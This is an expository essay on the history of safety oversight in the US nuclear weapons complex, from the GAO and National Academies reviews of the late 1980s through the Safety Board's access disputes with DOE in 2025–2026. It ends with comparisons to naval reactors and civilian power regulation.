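The Academies' second major study, the National Research Council's *The Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1989), extended the review from the reactors to management, safety, health and the environment across the complex. Its committee concluded that virtually every facility had contamination on site and that many had it off site. The Academies' reports of 1988 and 1989 also listed faults in everyday practice. Workers at some plants wore respirators routinely, which the reviewers took as a sign that maintenance and housekeeping had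 failed. Medical departments mostly dealt with problems after they arose. At Hanford and Rocky Flats, plutonium had collected in exhaust ducts beyond the filters, where it should not have been. Competent internal inspectors could have found these problems.

### Advice without enforcement

Safety appraisals could identify a problem without anyone having to fix it. Rezendes testified that DOE had historically been slow to correct problems that its own appraisals had identified. The department already knew about those problems, so better information would not have been enough to get them fixed promptly.

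The Academies' 1987 committee recommended an independent panel to advise the Secretary. Herrington set one up under John Ahearne, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. GAO tested the panel's charter against five requirements for effective oversight:

1. independence from DOE
2. technical expertise
3. the ability to review facilities as needed
4. clear authority to make DOE address its findings
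5. public access to those findings

The panel was not independent, because the Secretary appointed its members, DOE paid for its work, and it had to coordinate any new inquiry with the Secretary. It also lacked authority, since the Secretary could ignore its advice without giving a reason. GAO could not tell from the charter whether the panel would publish its unclassified conclusions.

GAO was assessing the panel's design and did not claim that Ahearne's group had done poor work. The group reviewed some of the most serious hazards in the complex, including the storage of highly radioactive waste at Hanford. But it depended on a Secretary who wanted to listen. GAO asked Congress to establish an outside body by law, and Congress created the Safety Board later in 1988.

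### Watkins and the Tiger Teams

James Watkins, a retired admiral, became Energy Secretary in 1989 and accepted much of the criticism. He blamed a culture of secrecy and concluded that DOE's system for overseeing environment, safety and health had failed, mainly because of confusion about who was responsible for what. Headquarters managers, field offices and the safety office all had a role, and DOE's written orders were too vague to hold any of them to account. He also said that over the previous 40 years, field offices had gained too much freedom in managing contractors.

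Watkins sent inspection groups called Tiger Teams to DOE's sites. Each team examined a site's environment, safety and health programs and checked its compliance with federal, state and local law and DOE's own requirements. The team reported to the Secretary independently of the site's managers. Inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration later joined the teams.

By March 1990 analysts had reviewed the first six Tiger Team assessments and found that responsibility for safety was poorly defined and poorly understood, management systems lacked the discipline to carry out safety programs, and the sites were short of qualified people. The Academies and GAO had said much the same. The Tiger Teams' agreement adds some weight to those earlier conclusions because the teams came mostly from DOE, which had little reason to exaggerate its own faults. But it is not fully independent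 confirmation, since the teams worked after years of published criticism and probably knew what to look for.

Watkins also required that environment, safety and health count for at least 51 percent of the evaluation used to set a contractor's bonus, and that headquarters approve every bonus. In January 1990 he proposed making contractors pay some costs that DOE had reimbursed, including fines for breaking environmental laws.

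The reforms had mixed results. For its 1993 report, GAO interviewed 174 senior managers at DOE's headquarters, field offices and laboratories. Most supported the reforms, but more than 90 percent of the 114 DOE managers whom GAO asked said that lines of authority still needed clarifying. Field offices were receiving inconsistent instructions from as many as eight assistant secretaries. Watkins had created an office to recruit technical staff, but it had achieved little and DOE had closed it.

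The safety office also remained weak. *Hazards Ahead*, a 1993 Office of Technology Assessment study of cleanup workers' safety, reports that the office had too few qualified field staff to monitor contractors and no direct authority to enforce workplace safety rules. A determined Secretary could order inspections and change bonuses within months, but giving the department enough expertise to supervise its contractors took much longer.

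### The sites as reviewers understood them in 1991

In *Complex Cleanup*, the Office of Technology Assessment could not say which site posed the greatest or most immediate danger, because the data did not exist and DOE had not managed to produce a comprehensive and credible evaluation. Serious efforts to map the contamination had started only in the previous few years, and most sites would need at least five more years to finish. GAO had already found contamination hundreds to thousands of times above the standards in groundwater and soil at many sites.

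Cost estimates were just as uncertain. GAO estimated that cleaning up and modernizing the complex would cost up to $155 billion. DOE planned to spend more than $30 billion on cleanup and waste in the five years from 1992, but most people thought this would pay only for finding out how big the problem was. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the work to take decades and said some sites would never return to their original condition.

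DOE maintained that the contamination posed no "imminent threat" to public health. Outsiders had too little data to confirm or refute this. The Office of Technology Assessment thought DOE lacked the capability and the credibility to handle some of the questions involved.

### How often reviewers blamed classification

The reviewers seldom named classification as a main cause. Rezendes listed five management problems, none of them secrecy: the emphasis on production, poor oversight, the lack of a strategic plan, too much reliance on contractors and too few technical staff. In its 1988 report on oversight, GAO raised only the narrower question of whether unclassified findings would reach Congress and the public. The Academies' 1987 committee wanted most of the new advisory panel's work to be unclassified, which suggests its members thought experts could discuss reactor safety openly without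 revealing weapons secrets.

The reviewers' silence about secrecy is weaker evidence than it looks. GAO's auditors and the Academies' experts had been let in, so secrecy obstructed them less than it did neighbors or reporters. They were also asked to judge DOE's management, so they explained their findings in terms of budgets, staff and lines of authority.

In its 1993 report, GAO looked further back and did give secrecy a part. The AEC had supervised its contractors under a philosophy of "least interference", and a "culture of extreme secrecy" had then shielded the companies from outside scrutiny. On this account, weak supervision allowed the problems to develop, and secrecy helped them last by keeping away people who might have objected. Offenhauer also links secrecy and self-policing, arguing that the end of the arms race removed the main justification for both.

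The mercury losses are these reviews' clearest case of classification directly hiding a hazard, because the figures were in a classified report. At Fernald and the Savannah River reactors, the reviewers mostly described missing records, unapproved safety analyses and undefined standards. Even if DOE had declassified all the files at those sites, an uncleared outsider could not have learned much more from them.

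## Independent oversight since 1988 and its weakening in 2025 and 2026

Between 1988 and 1992, Congress and the states gave outsiders new ways to question DOE's safety decisions and to penalize violations at its plants. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) and allowed DOE to fine its contractors. Washington State obtained an enforceable agreement on the Hanford cleanup, and a later statute let states fine DOE itself over hazardous waste. But DOE continued to regulate its own nuclear safety, and in 2025 and 2026 it withdrew some of the access the Board depends on.

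### The Safety Board's powers

The Safety Board has five seats, which the President fills with the Senate's consent. It has about 130 employees, according to SRS Watch's *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026), a post by an advocacy group near Savannah River. They cover roughly 100 nuclear facilities at 10 sites, according to GAO's 2025 review of the Board. Resident inspectors watch hazardous operations at five of the sites, and the Board also takes safety complaints from workers and the public, as Sosson notes.

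By law, the Secretary of Energy must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. According to the Board's April 29, 2026 letter to the Secretary, the Secretary may deny access to an individual who lacks a security clearance or does not need the access for their duties, but has no general power to refuse. Congress excluded the safety of the weapons themselves from the Board's work but let it see any weapons information it needs for the rest of that work. The Board must keep protected information confidential. Its reviewers therefore hold security clearances, and DOE can't lawfully keep them out of a building just because the work inside is secret.

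The Board's main tool is a published formal recommendation, which the Secretary must accept or reject. Acceptance commits DOE to a plan for carrying it out. The Board can also hold hearings and require DOE to report on a problem by a set date, but it can't order a change, fine anyone or close a plant. In 1988 GAO faulted Secretary Herrington's advisory panel for lacking both independence and authority. The Safety Board was independent, but its authority was limited to requiring DOE to respond.

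DOE has sometimes rejected the Board's recommendations, including one in 2019 on Savannah River's tritium buildings, where the Board feared that a fire after an earthquake could give nearby workers large radiation doses. Recommendations that DOE accepted have not always produced results either. In 2021 the Secretary accepted a recommendation to strengthen DOE's nuclear safety requirements, and DOE promised a new safety order by December 2024. According to the Board's January 2026 report to Congress, the department said in May 2025 that it could no longer estimate when the order would be ready.

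### Fines, cleanup deadlines and the states

The Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988 let DOE fine a contractor up to $100,000 a day for each violation of its nuclear safety rules, and made knowing and willful violations a crime. But Congress exempted several nonprofit operators from the fines, including the University of California, which ran the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. Congress ended that exemption in 2005. Enforcement still depends on DOE's willingness to fine a contractor it may find hard to replace.

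DOE, the EPA and Washington's Department of Ecology signed the Hanford agreement in May 1989. It put some enforcement outside DOE by setting cleanup deadlines for the site that the state could enforce in court. The parties have since renegotiated many of the deadlines, partly because the work proved harder than DOE had expected. The agreement covers waste and cleanup but gives the state no authority over nuclear safety.

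Ohio instead sought civil penalties for past violations, in a 1986 suit against DOE over pollution from Fernald. In *DOE v. Ohio*, decided in April 1992, the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly waived the federal government's immunity from such penalties under either the Clean Water Act or the hazardous waste law. A court could still impose fines to make DOE obey an order, but DOE risked no state penalty for a violation until someone had discovered it, sued and won a court order.

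Congress responded that October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states fine federal agencies for past violations of the hazardous waste law. It did not make the same change to the Clean Water Act. No site could lawfully store mixed waste permanently, a problem that had troubled the Rocky Flats prosecutors. For three years, the act protected DOE from fines for storing this waste, and it required DOE to draw up treatment plans for the states or the EPA to approve.

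### The plan for full outside regulation

In 1995 an advisory committee to DOE recommended that outside agencies regulate almost all safety at the department's nuclear facilities. John Ahearne, who had led Herrington's panel, co-chaired the committee. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced in December 1996 that DOE would seek a law transferring its nuclear safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over about ten years.

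The two agencies first tried the idea at three places: a research laboratory in Berkeley, a radiochemical facility at Oak Ridge and a storage basin for spent fuel at Savannah River. Afterward, the commission thought it could regulate such facilities without great difficulty, while DOE doubted that the benefits would justify the cost and disruption. Secretary Bill Richardson dropped the plan in 1999, and Congress never passed the necessary law. The trials did not include a plant that made weapons parts, so they could not show whether a civilian regulator could handle classified production.

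DOE therefore still regulates itself, as the Safety Board's acting chairman, Thomas Summers, pointed out in a July 2025 letter quoted in ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB wants to know how smaller DOE will protect safety* (2025).

### What improved

The clearest improvement is that the public learns about problems sooner. The power surge of 1960 and the melted fuel rods of 1970 at Savannah River became widely known only in 1988, 28 and 18 years later. In August 2026, two near misses occurred at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's underground repository for plutonium-contaminated waste in New Mexico. The Safety Board's staff described them in a September report, which the trade publication ExchangeMonitor covered in October in *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026). The events are not alike, and some accidents may still go unreported, but the delay fell from decades to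 about a month because inspectors publish what they see.

It is harder to show that the Board made the plants safer. One of the better cases began in May 1994, when the Board warned about plutonium and spent fuel that DOE had left in unstable forms when production stopped. The material included solutions in old tanks and fuel corroding in water basins. The Board wanted DOE to deal with the most urgent material within two or three years. DOE accepted the recommendation but fell so far behind that the Board issued another in 2000. Hanford did not finish stabilizing its plutonium until 2004. The hazard shrank, and the Board kept attention on it, but DOE would presumably have had to deal with the corroding fuel eventually.

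No one has a reliable estimate of the reforms' effect on accidents or exposures. Many plants fell idle as the Cold War ended, which would probably have reduced accidents anyway. Every site came under the Safety Board at the same time, so there is no comparable group of plants without it. Lawsuits, the Rocky Flats raid and Secretary Watkins's own changes overlapped with the new laws. Better inspection can also make a site's record look worse, because it finds violations that would previously have gone unrecorded. DOE is now increasing production while it rewrites its rules and restricts the Board, so if accidents become more common, it will again be hard to tell which change was responsible.

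The Board also had its own failings. Earlier assessments described in GAO's 2025 review found that the Board's planning and effectiveness had deteriorated, largely because its members could not work together. Outside bodies had made 41 recommendations for fixing its management, and the Board had fully carried out 36 of them by 2025.

### The 2018 order

In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which sharply limited the Board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily. The order also defined public safety as the safety of people outside a site's boundary. ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018) gave an example of a hazard the Board might no longer be able to address. In 2012 the Board had recommended decontaminating a building at Savannah River, where a fire could have exposed more than 1,000 workers to radiation thousands of times above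 recommended annual limits.

At a public hearing that August, the Board's staff testified that they had struggled to get information since the order took effect, including documents about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos. DOE officials denied that the department was changing its approach to safety and refused to suspend the order, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

Congress sided with the Board in the defense act for fiscal year 2020, which narrowed the Secretary's grounds for refusing access and confirmed that the Board could see "deliberative" information, meaning papers officials write while still making a decision. GAO then concluded that DOE had wrongly tried to decide for itself what access the Board should have. DOE replaced the order with a revised one. In 2021 Congress told the two agencies to put their working relationship in writing, and they signed an agreement in February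 2022 and a supplement that June. The supplement covered details such as the Board's electronic access to site databases.

The 2018 dispute suggests the system could correct itself. The Board had enough members to hold a hearing, and Congress was willing to change the law.

### A board with one member

By 2025 the Board was much weaker. In January it fell to two members, one short of the three it needs for a quorum to conduct official business. It had lost its quorum only once before, within the previous two years. In the Seattle Times article *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*, Malone blames both presidents for leaving the seats empty.

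Summers's term ended on October 18, 2025, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers, including the power to require reports from DOE, so that the staff could keep working (Shetty 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). GAO had warned that a single member could not issue recommendations or hold hearings. Board officials had also told GAO that DOE might take the staff's technical letters less seriously if the Board lacked its full membership.

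Lee was still the Board's only member in August 2026. That November, in *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), an announcement of a briefing by critics of DOE's policy, the Arms Control Association complained that the White House had not nominated enough members to restore the Board.

### Fire protection at PULSE

The Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation (PULSE) is a set of shafts and tunnels about 1,000 feet below the Nevada desert. Scientists there test nuclear material with high explosives, in amounts and arrangements that should not start a nuclear chain reaction. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that makes and maintains warheads, is building two new experimental areas there and plans to run more experiments and use larger quantities of explosive and nuclear material.

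The main worry is fire. Vehicles and electrical cables supply fuel, and the people underground have only portable extinguishers. The experiment takes place inside a steel confinement vessel, but the assembled package can stand outside it for an unlimited time beforehand. If a fire set off the explosives during that time, the explosion could turn the nuclear material into breathable dust. With no safeguards working, a worker 100 meters away could receive more than 100 rem, over 160 times what an average US resident receives in a year. These figures come from the letter the Safety Board sent to the Secretary on October 17, 2025, the day before Summers left.

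NNSA had planned since 2012 to install an automatic system to put out such a fire. By 2022 the contractor had settled on a "hybrid mist" design, which sprays water and nitrogen. Its safety analysis relied on the system in 20 accident scenarios. An employee of NNSA's Nevada office formally objected to the design in March 2023, so NNSA had a team compare the alternatives, including having no system.

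The team set three possible grounds for an exemption from DOE's requirement: no suitable system existed, there was no fire hazard, or an urgent national need left no time. In October 2023, it found that none applied and that the mist system was the best choice.

On April 7, 2025, NNSA's acting administrator ordered the designers to stop work on the system. The contractor had instead proposed extra exits, fire barriers and refuges, which the administrator expected to protect the workers. In a letter welcoming the agency's new head, the Safety Board called this a significant change made very late in the design. Its staff tried for five months to discuss the plan with NNSA and were still waiting in late September, when NNSA's leaders conditionally approved a permanent exemption. They required the contractor to complete more fire modeling by April 2, 2027, and to show that its remaining safeguards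 would be effective, according to DNFSB's *NNSS Report for October 2025* (2025).

NNSA made the change because nitrogen can suffocate people in a confined space and because officials expected the spray nozzles to be difficult to maintain. The Board replied that the 2023 team had already addressed the suffocation risk with early alarms, a delay before the spray started, and breathing equipment. It also thought the maintenance requirements were light, since the nozzles needed only regular visual inspections.

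The Board agreed that the new plan would help people escape, and one of the new exits addressed a concern the Board had raised in 2024. But under the plan, a fire too large for portable extinguishers could burn next to an exposed package until it ran out of fuel. The Board feared that the contractor would rely on procedures, which can fail when people make mistakes.

The condition gives NNSA a chance to correct an error before the larger experiments begin. One of the two new areas is not due to start until spring 2028, a year after the modeling deadline. But NNSA stopped designing the system before doing the analysis meant to show that the laboratory could manage without it, and reversing that decision will now be more expensive. The Board had lost the chance to advise the Secretary before NNSA made the decision, though it could tell the public about it afterwards.

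### The March 2026 memo and the eight denials

The Safety Board's July 1, 2025 report to Congress listed no denials of access for the first half of the year. In January 2026 the Board reported delays but still no formal refusals. Relations then deteriorated quickly. On March 10, two senior officials sent DOE's field managers a memo on dealing with the Board. The Board later published the memo in full. Seven weeks after the memo was sent, one of the two officials, Greg Sosson, gave a presentation that described the Board's access and tools in neutral terms.

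The memo told field staff to cooperate with requests within the Board's authority. If they doubted that a request qualified, they were to provide nothing and refer it to headquarters. The officials made three legal claims, and the Board disputed all of them:

- **Jurisdiction.** The officials said DOE could refuse requests that went beyond the Board's authority, which covers only defense nuclear facilities. The Board replied that the law requires the access that "the Board considers necessary".
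- **Drafts.** The officials said the Board could review only safety standards already in force and could not see drafts or deliberative papers. The Board pointed to the 2020 amendment, which forbids it to publish deliberative information and so assumes that it will receive some.
- **Weapons.** The officials cited the exclusion of weapon safety from the Board's functions. The Board noted that they had left out the next sentence of the statute, which gives it access to weapons information that it needs.

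The Board has the better argument on drafts and weapons, because the text of the law is fairly direct and Congress had recently rejected DOE's position on drafts. DOE's point about jurisdiction is stronger, because the Board has a right only to information it needs for its responsibilities, and some DOE buildings fall outside them. But if DOE alone decides each case, it controls how far the Board can review it.

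In its report to Congress of July 10, 2026, the Board listed eight requests that DOE had explicitly denied since January:

| Information or meeting | DOE's reason or action |
|---|---|
| NNSA's regular safety call with its sites | The call was only for NNSA and its contractors |
| Reports from the Nevada office's safety and operations managers | The office stopped sending them, then resumed with parts blacked out |
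| The Nevada office's schedule of safety-analysis work | The office did the same |
| Weekly highlights from Y-12 | They contained deliberative information |
| Planning meetings on building upgrades | The talks were preliminary and largely about facilities outside the Board's authority |
| Expert reviews behind two permanent safety exemptions at Pantex | The reviews were for internal use |
| Meetings of the council that plans subcritical experiments | NNSA cited an "internal review" |
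| The schedule of those experiments | It went beyond the Board's mission |

DOE was acting as the operator and decision-maker when it withheld the information from people it had already cleared to see secrets, and none of the stated reasons was classification.

Most of the eight denials cut off a regular meeting or series of reports, which is how inspectors learn what to ask for. They therefore matter more than their number suggests, even though DOE gives the Board over 3,000 documents a year by Sosson's count. The Board also listed 17 other items that DOE had neither delivered nor formally refused, although a few of them had become moot. One was a review of the electrical testers that workers use on warheads at Pantex, where a stray current could reach the explosives. NNSA cooperated until March 11, the day after the memo's date, and then paused to consider whether the Board had jurisdiction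 over the subject. The Board could not complete the review.

The Board called these the worst access problems in its history, though its staff still had some access. In April 2026 they toured facilities in Nevada and discussed earthquake safety with the contractor (DNFSB, *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026*, 2026). Some DOE officials argued that the department did not have to answer certain requests while the Board lacked a quorum. The Board said its right to information did not depend on how many members it had. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) covered the dispute's effects in Nevada on November 23.

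### Project Velocity and the rewritten safety rules

DOE is also changing the rules that the Board checks it against. Under Project Velocity, it is reviewing about 80 departmental orders to decide which requirements to keep, revise or drop. Tri-Valley CAREs, an advocacy group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, complains that DOE has told the public little about which orders these are. In May 2026 DOE also added expiry dates to several of its regulations, which will lapse unless officials renew them.

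DOE used to circulate draft safety directives through a system that let its own experts and the Board comment. According to the Board's April letter, DOE has stopped using that system. Because of this change and the memo's position on drafts, the Board may not see a new safety rule until it is already in force.

One change concerns ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), the principle that operators must keep radiation doses below the legal limit where they reasonably can. The Board asked for a copy of the memo in which Energy Secretary Chris Wright approved removing ALARA from all DOE rules. It had not received the memo by July 2026, although in January journalists had reported on what seems to be the same document.

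A requirement can also weaken without anyone rewriting it. NNSA's Nevada office told its contractor to treat a neighboring Air Force range as part of the site when calculating radiation doses to the public, according to DNFSB's *NNSS Report for February 2026* (2026). Moving the boundary outward puts the nearest member of the public farther away, so the calculated dose from the same accident may fall, possibly below the level at which DOE requires extra safeguards. One of the affected buildings had parts that did not meet its earthquake standard. The change is defensible if the Air Force can keep people out and evacuate the range in an emergency, and the office told the contractor to make sure of that. The Board's staff were still studying the consequences at the time of the report.

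### Reactor rules that only companies had seen

DOE made a separate set of changes for experimental commercial reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to approve at least three of these reactors, with the goal of having them running by July 4, 2026. Because the reactors came under a DOE program, the department, rather than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, could authorize them. Officials then rewrote more than a dozen safety and security orders and shared the new versions with the ten companies in the program but not with the public.

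Brumfiel (2026) revealed the new orders on January 28 in an NPR report, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*. DOE had cut more than 750 pages, leaving the orders about a third as long as before. It had replaced over 500 pages on security with 23. The new orders dropped ALARA and the requirement to put a named engineer in charge of each critical safety system. They also raised the worker radiation dose that triggers an official accident investigation. An earlier order had prohibited most discharges of radioactive material into public sewers, but the new one advised companies to avoid them.

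DOE could keep these orders private without a secrecy law because it can legally revise its internal orders without public comment, though it must publish proposed changes to federal regulations. In February 2026, in reply to a Freedom of Information Act request, it told NPR that the orders were available online. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that DOE said it had given companies early copies as part of an "iterative effort". The copies NPR had seen were marked "Approved", with no indication that they were drafts.

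The press and a records request revealed these changes much faster than they had revealed those at Hanford. DOE had begun removing ALARA from the orders by August 2025, and the public learned of the changes within about six months. But the companies had already been using the orders to plan their reactors, and residents near the sites had no chance to object beforehand.

### DOE's case for the changes

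DOE maintains that it can cut requirements without reducing safety. In the March memo, the two officials called safety a core part of the department's mission. They also reminded field managers that the Board is an adviser and that DOE is accountable for how the plants run. The department told NPR that it had modernized its approval process "while maintaining safety and security standards".

The directors of the weapons laboratories say DOE usually adds requirements after particular incidents and then finds them almost impossible to remove, even when they no longer justify the effort. They want to match oversight to the level of risk and use ordinary commercial standards where hazards are low. Tri-Valley CAREs replies that many of those incidents were serious accidents and that the rules exist to prevent more of them. Both can be right about different rules, so the choice of rules matters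 more than the number of pages.

Some outside experts accept part of DOE's case. Kathryn Huff, who headed DOE's nuclear energy office under President Biden, told NPR that ALARA was worth reconsidering because operators had often applied it beyond what was reasonable. Relaxing it could allow thinner shielding and longer shifts, which would make reactors cheaper to build and run. Wright also cited economic burdens and said the change was consistent with the scientific evidence. But Huff thought DOE had clearly loosened its environmental rules and should have opened the changes to public discussion. Christopher Hanson, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whom Trump had dismissed, doubted that shorter rules would save time, because companies would be less sure how to comply.

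The best evidence for DOE's claim would be technical analysis showing that a shorter rule or an exemption protects people equally well. NNSA has such reviews for two permanent exemptions from its basic nuclear safety requirements at Pantex, but it has refused to give them to the Board. The analyses may be sound, but until DOE shares them, outsiders have to rely on the department's own judgment, as they did before 1988.

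DOE has also reduced local scrutiny. In August 2026 it shrank the citizens' board that advises on Hanford's cleanup and began appointing members as individuals rather than as representatives of organizations. The department said the changes would give more local people a chance to take part, but the director of the watchdog group Hanford Challenge said they gutted transparency and oversight (OPB, *US Department of Energy whittles down Hanford board*, 2026).

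## Comparison with naval reactors, civilian power plants and warhead design

The weapons plants were secret, regulated themselves and worked under constant pressure to produce, so their history alone can't show which of these conditions caused the damage. Other US nuclear programs shared only some of them. The Navy's reactor program was secret and largely regulated itself, yet it reports a good safety record. Civilian power plants were much more open, and from 1975 they had a separate regulator. Warhead design was as secret as the weapons plants, but engineers with clearances found serious faults and spent years trying to get them fixed.

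### The Navy's reactors

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, designs and looks after the reactors that drive US submarines and aircraft carriers. It belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy (DOE), and Admiral Hyman Rickover led it for its first three decades. DOE's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) reports 97 operating reactors and more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience as of December 2024. By April 2026 the ships had traveled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026).

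The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* says that no American vessel has had a reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed people or the environment. Two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion*, sank with their entire crews in the 1960s, but the Navy does not count either loss as a reactor accident.

A 1982 executive order, which Congress later wrote into law, lets the Naval Reactors program set and enforce its own safety standards. The program is exempt from oversight by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Safety Board. The law also bars the public from seeing technical information about the ships' reactors, even when it is unclassified. Yet Naval Reactors does not have a record like Hanford's, which suggests that secrecy and self-regulation are not enough to cause serious harm.

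In August 1989 a House subcommittee chairman, Mike Synar, asked GAO to investigate allegations of unsafe conditions at Knolls, a program laboratory in New York. GAO (1991) covered the program's two laboratories and the nine land-based reactors built for training crews. The auditors had full access to the program's information. They invited more than 4,000 Knolls workers to contact them outside working hours to report problems, and their own nuclear engineer examined the reactor designs.

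GAO read more than 1,700 of about 12,000 incident reports, including every one since 1983 that the program had rated as more significant than usual. It found no accident that had damaged reactor fuel. In exposure records going back to 1967, nobody exceeded the federal limit of 5 rem a year.

GAO was not usually lenient toward DOE. Victor Rezendes, who signed the naval report, had also listed the weapons complex's management failures in his 1990 testimony. In testimony quoted in the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *GAO Testimony on ESH at NR Facilities*, GAO told Congress that it was a pleasure to discuss "a positive program in DOE".

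The auditors did find faults. For three months in 1986, Navy personnel removing asbestos at a Knolls site worked in air that exceeded federal exposure limits. The laboratories had also buried chemical waste for decades, and groundwater at one of them, Bettis in Pennsylvania, contained a solvent at levels above drinking-water standards.

GAO also checked whether the program was using classification to hide problems. It questioned the classification of 11 documents out of thousands, and the program's classifiers agreed that six did not need it. One of the 11 described a mild electric shock from a vending machine. Unclassified files described chemical spills, asbestos problems and radioactive contamination. GAO concluded that the program was overcautious rather than deceptive, although its secrecy had fed public mistrust. GAO did not draw a random sample, but its review is still the best evidence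 that a classified program can record its failures honestly.

### Why the Navy may have done better

The usual explanation begins with central technical authority. A small headquarters controls the laboratories, shipyards, suppliers and training schools, and is responsible for each reactor from design to disposal. In 1991 about 300 engineers at headquarters and in the field offices reviewed reactor designs and modifications. DOE's weapons managers, by contrast, depended on contractors to find safety problems and propose fixes.

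Training was also demanding. A contractor's shift supervisor at a training reactor had a technical degree and then trained for at least five years, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required supervisors at commercial plants to have a high school diploma and four years of experience and training.

The program also expected staff to report very small errors. In one month of 1989, inspectors at the Idaho site recorded 199 radiological deficiencies, nearly all minor. At Savannah River, by contrast, staff had not reported most significant reactor events to headquarters. A high count of reported faults can therefore be a better sign than a low one when most of the faults are minor.

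Leadership was unusually personal and stable. Rickover interviewed every officer who applied to join the program and said of responsibility, "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished." Two later directors, Frank Bowman and Kirkland Donald, each served eight years.

These explanations are plausible, but they come largely from the program's admirers, and no one has compared the program with a similar navy that lacked these practices. The Navy's incentives also differed from those of the weapons complex. A reactor failure could disable a warship and endanger the crew living beside it, so safety usually served military output. At Rocky Flats, by contrast, drums of contaminated oil could leak for years without stopping production.

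Naval Reactors was also partly open to outsiders. It asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to review its land-based reactors and modified one after the commission raised a concern about possible releases in an accident. The Environmental Protection Agency and the states inspected its waste. But the commission could not order changes, and the program decided what to submit for review.

### How much of the naval record outsiders have checked

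Most of the evidence about reactors at sea comes from the naval reactor program itself. The program has published environmental reports since the 1960s and says they prove it has done no harm, but an agency's own measurements can't settle that question. GAO examined land-based reactors but did not review the ships. Those reactors were small and seldom ran at full power during training, so they were an easier test than a submarine on patrol.

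Some health evidence comes from outside the program. *Protection of People*, an account by the program, reports that a 1987 Yale study of about 76,000 submariners and a 1991 Johns Hopkins study of more than 70,000 shipyard workers found no cancer risk linked to radiation. A large release in port would also be hard to hide, since the ships visit more than 50 foreign countries and dependencies.

Even a complete and honest record leaves some doubt about safety, because serious accidents are rare. If each reactor had a 1 in 2,500 chance of a serious accident every year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 7,600 reactor-years. At that rate, today's 97 reactors would have a serious accident about every 26 years on average.

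GAO checked 247 reactor-years of the record. By the same calculation, those years alone could not rule out a yearly risk per reactor as high as about 1 in 80.

### The AEC as promoter and regulator

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both encouraged companies to build civilian nuclear power plants and decided whether those plants were safe enough to license. The first part of its annual report for 1965 is titled "Developmental and Promotional Activities".

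In 1957 the AEC published a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of the worst accident that scientists thought possible at a power reactor. They estimated up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. In 1964 Representative Chet Holifield asked the AEC to update the study before Congress considered extending the nuclear insurance law. Some officials expected less alarming results because engineers had improved the plants' safety equipment. But the reactors had also become larger and would contain more radioactive material.

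The new estimates reached 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The Brookhaven scientists left casualty figures out of their draft because the numbers were very uncertain and would alarm people. They also declined to estimate how likely such an accident was or to take the new safety equipment into account.

AEC officials fairly objected that a worst case without a probability is little help in judging the actual risk. But some also worried about politics. One official in the division that promoted reactors wanted to change the study's ground rules because opponents, including the coal industry, would use the results against nuclear power.

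Attempts to estimate the probability of an accident did not help, as Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. A contractor with little data could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another method gave odds so low that, even at its most pessimistic, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs would have had about one accident. AEC staff considered both estimates useless.

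The AEC did not publish the update. When opponents of nuclear power and Senator Mike Gravel asked for it, the AEC refused, although it promised Gravel a new study. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, says the Union of Concerned Scientists forced the AEC to release the update in 1973 with a Freedom of Information Act request.

Wellock notes that the update "was not secret". An agency with an interest in the industry's growth withheld an embarrassing study without classifying it. That makes the update a clearer example of a conflict of interest than most of the weapons records, which often also involved real military secrets.

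The AEC's conflict of interest did not always decide the outcome. In 1964 its regulatory staff opposed a reactor that the Pacific Gas and Electric Company wanted to build at Bodega Head, north of San Francisco, because no one could test whether it would survive a ground shift of up to three feet in an earthquake. The AEC's committee of safety experts had approved the plan. The AEC published both opinions, and the company withdrew after spending $4 million. Unlike the contractors at the weapons plants, civilian companies had to apply for a license and defend their plans in public.

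### The split of 1975 and Three Mile Island

By the early 1970s the AEC's double role had become hard to defend. In 1971 a federal court criticized how it handled environmental reviews. The next year, at hearings on emergency cooling systems, opponents accused it of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. When Congress abolished the AEC in 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian reactor licensing.

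The most serious accident at a US commercial power plant happened under this separate regulator four years later, on March 28, 1979. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

The Reactor Safety Study, which the AEC had commissioned and the new commission published in 1975, had already identified important weaknesses that later led to the accident, according to Wellock. But the study also contained faulty calculations and poor comparisons of risk, and critics attacked it so strongly that the commission partly rejected it early in 1979. Public information and an independent regulator were not enough to get the warning acted on in time.

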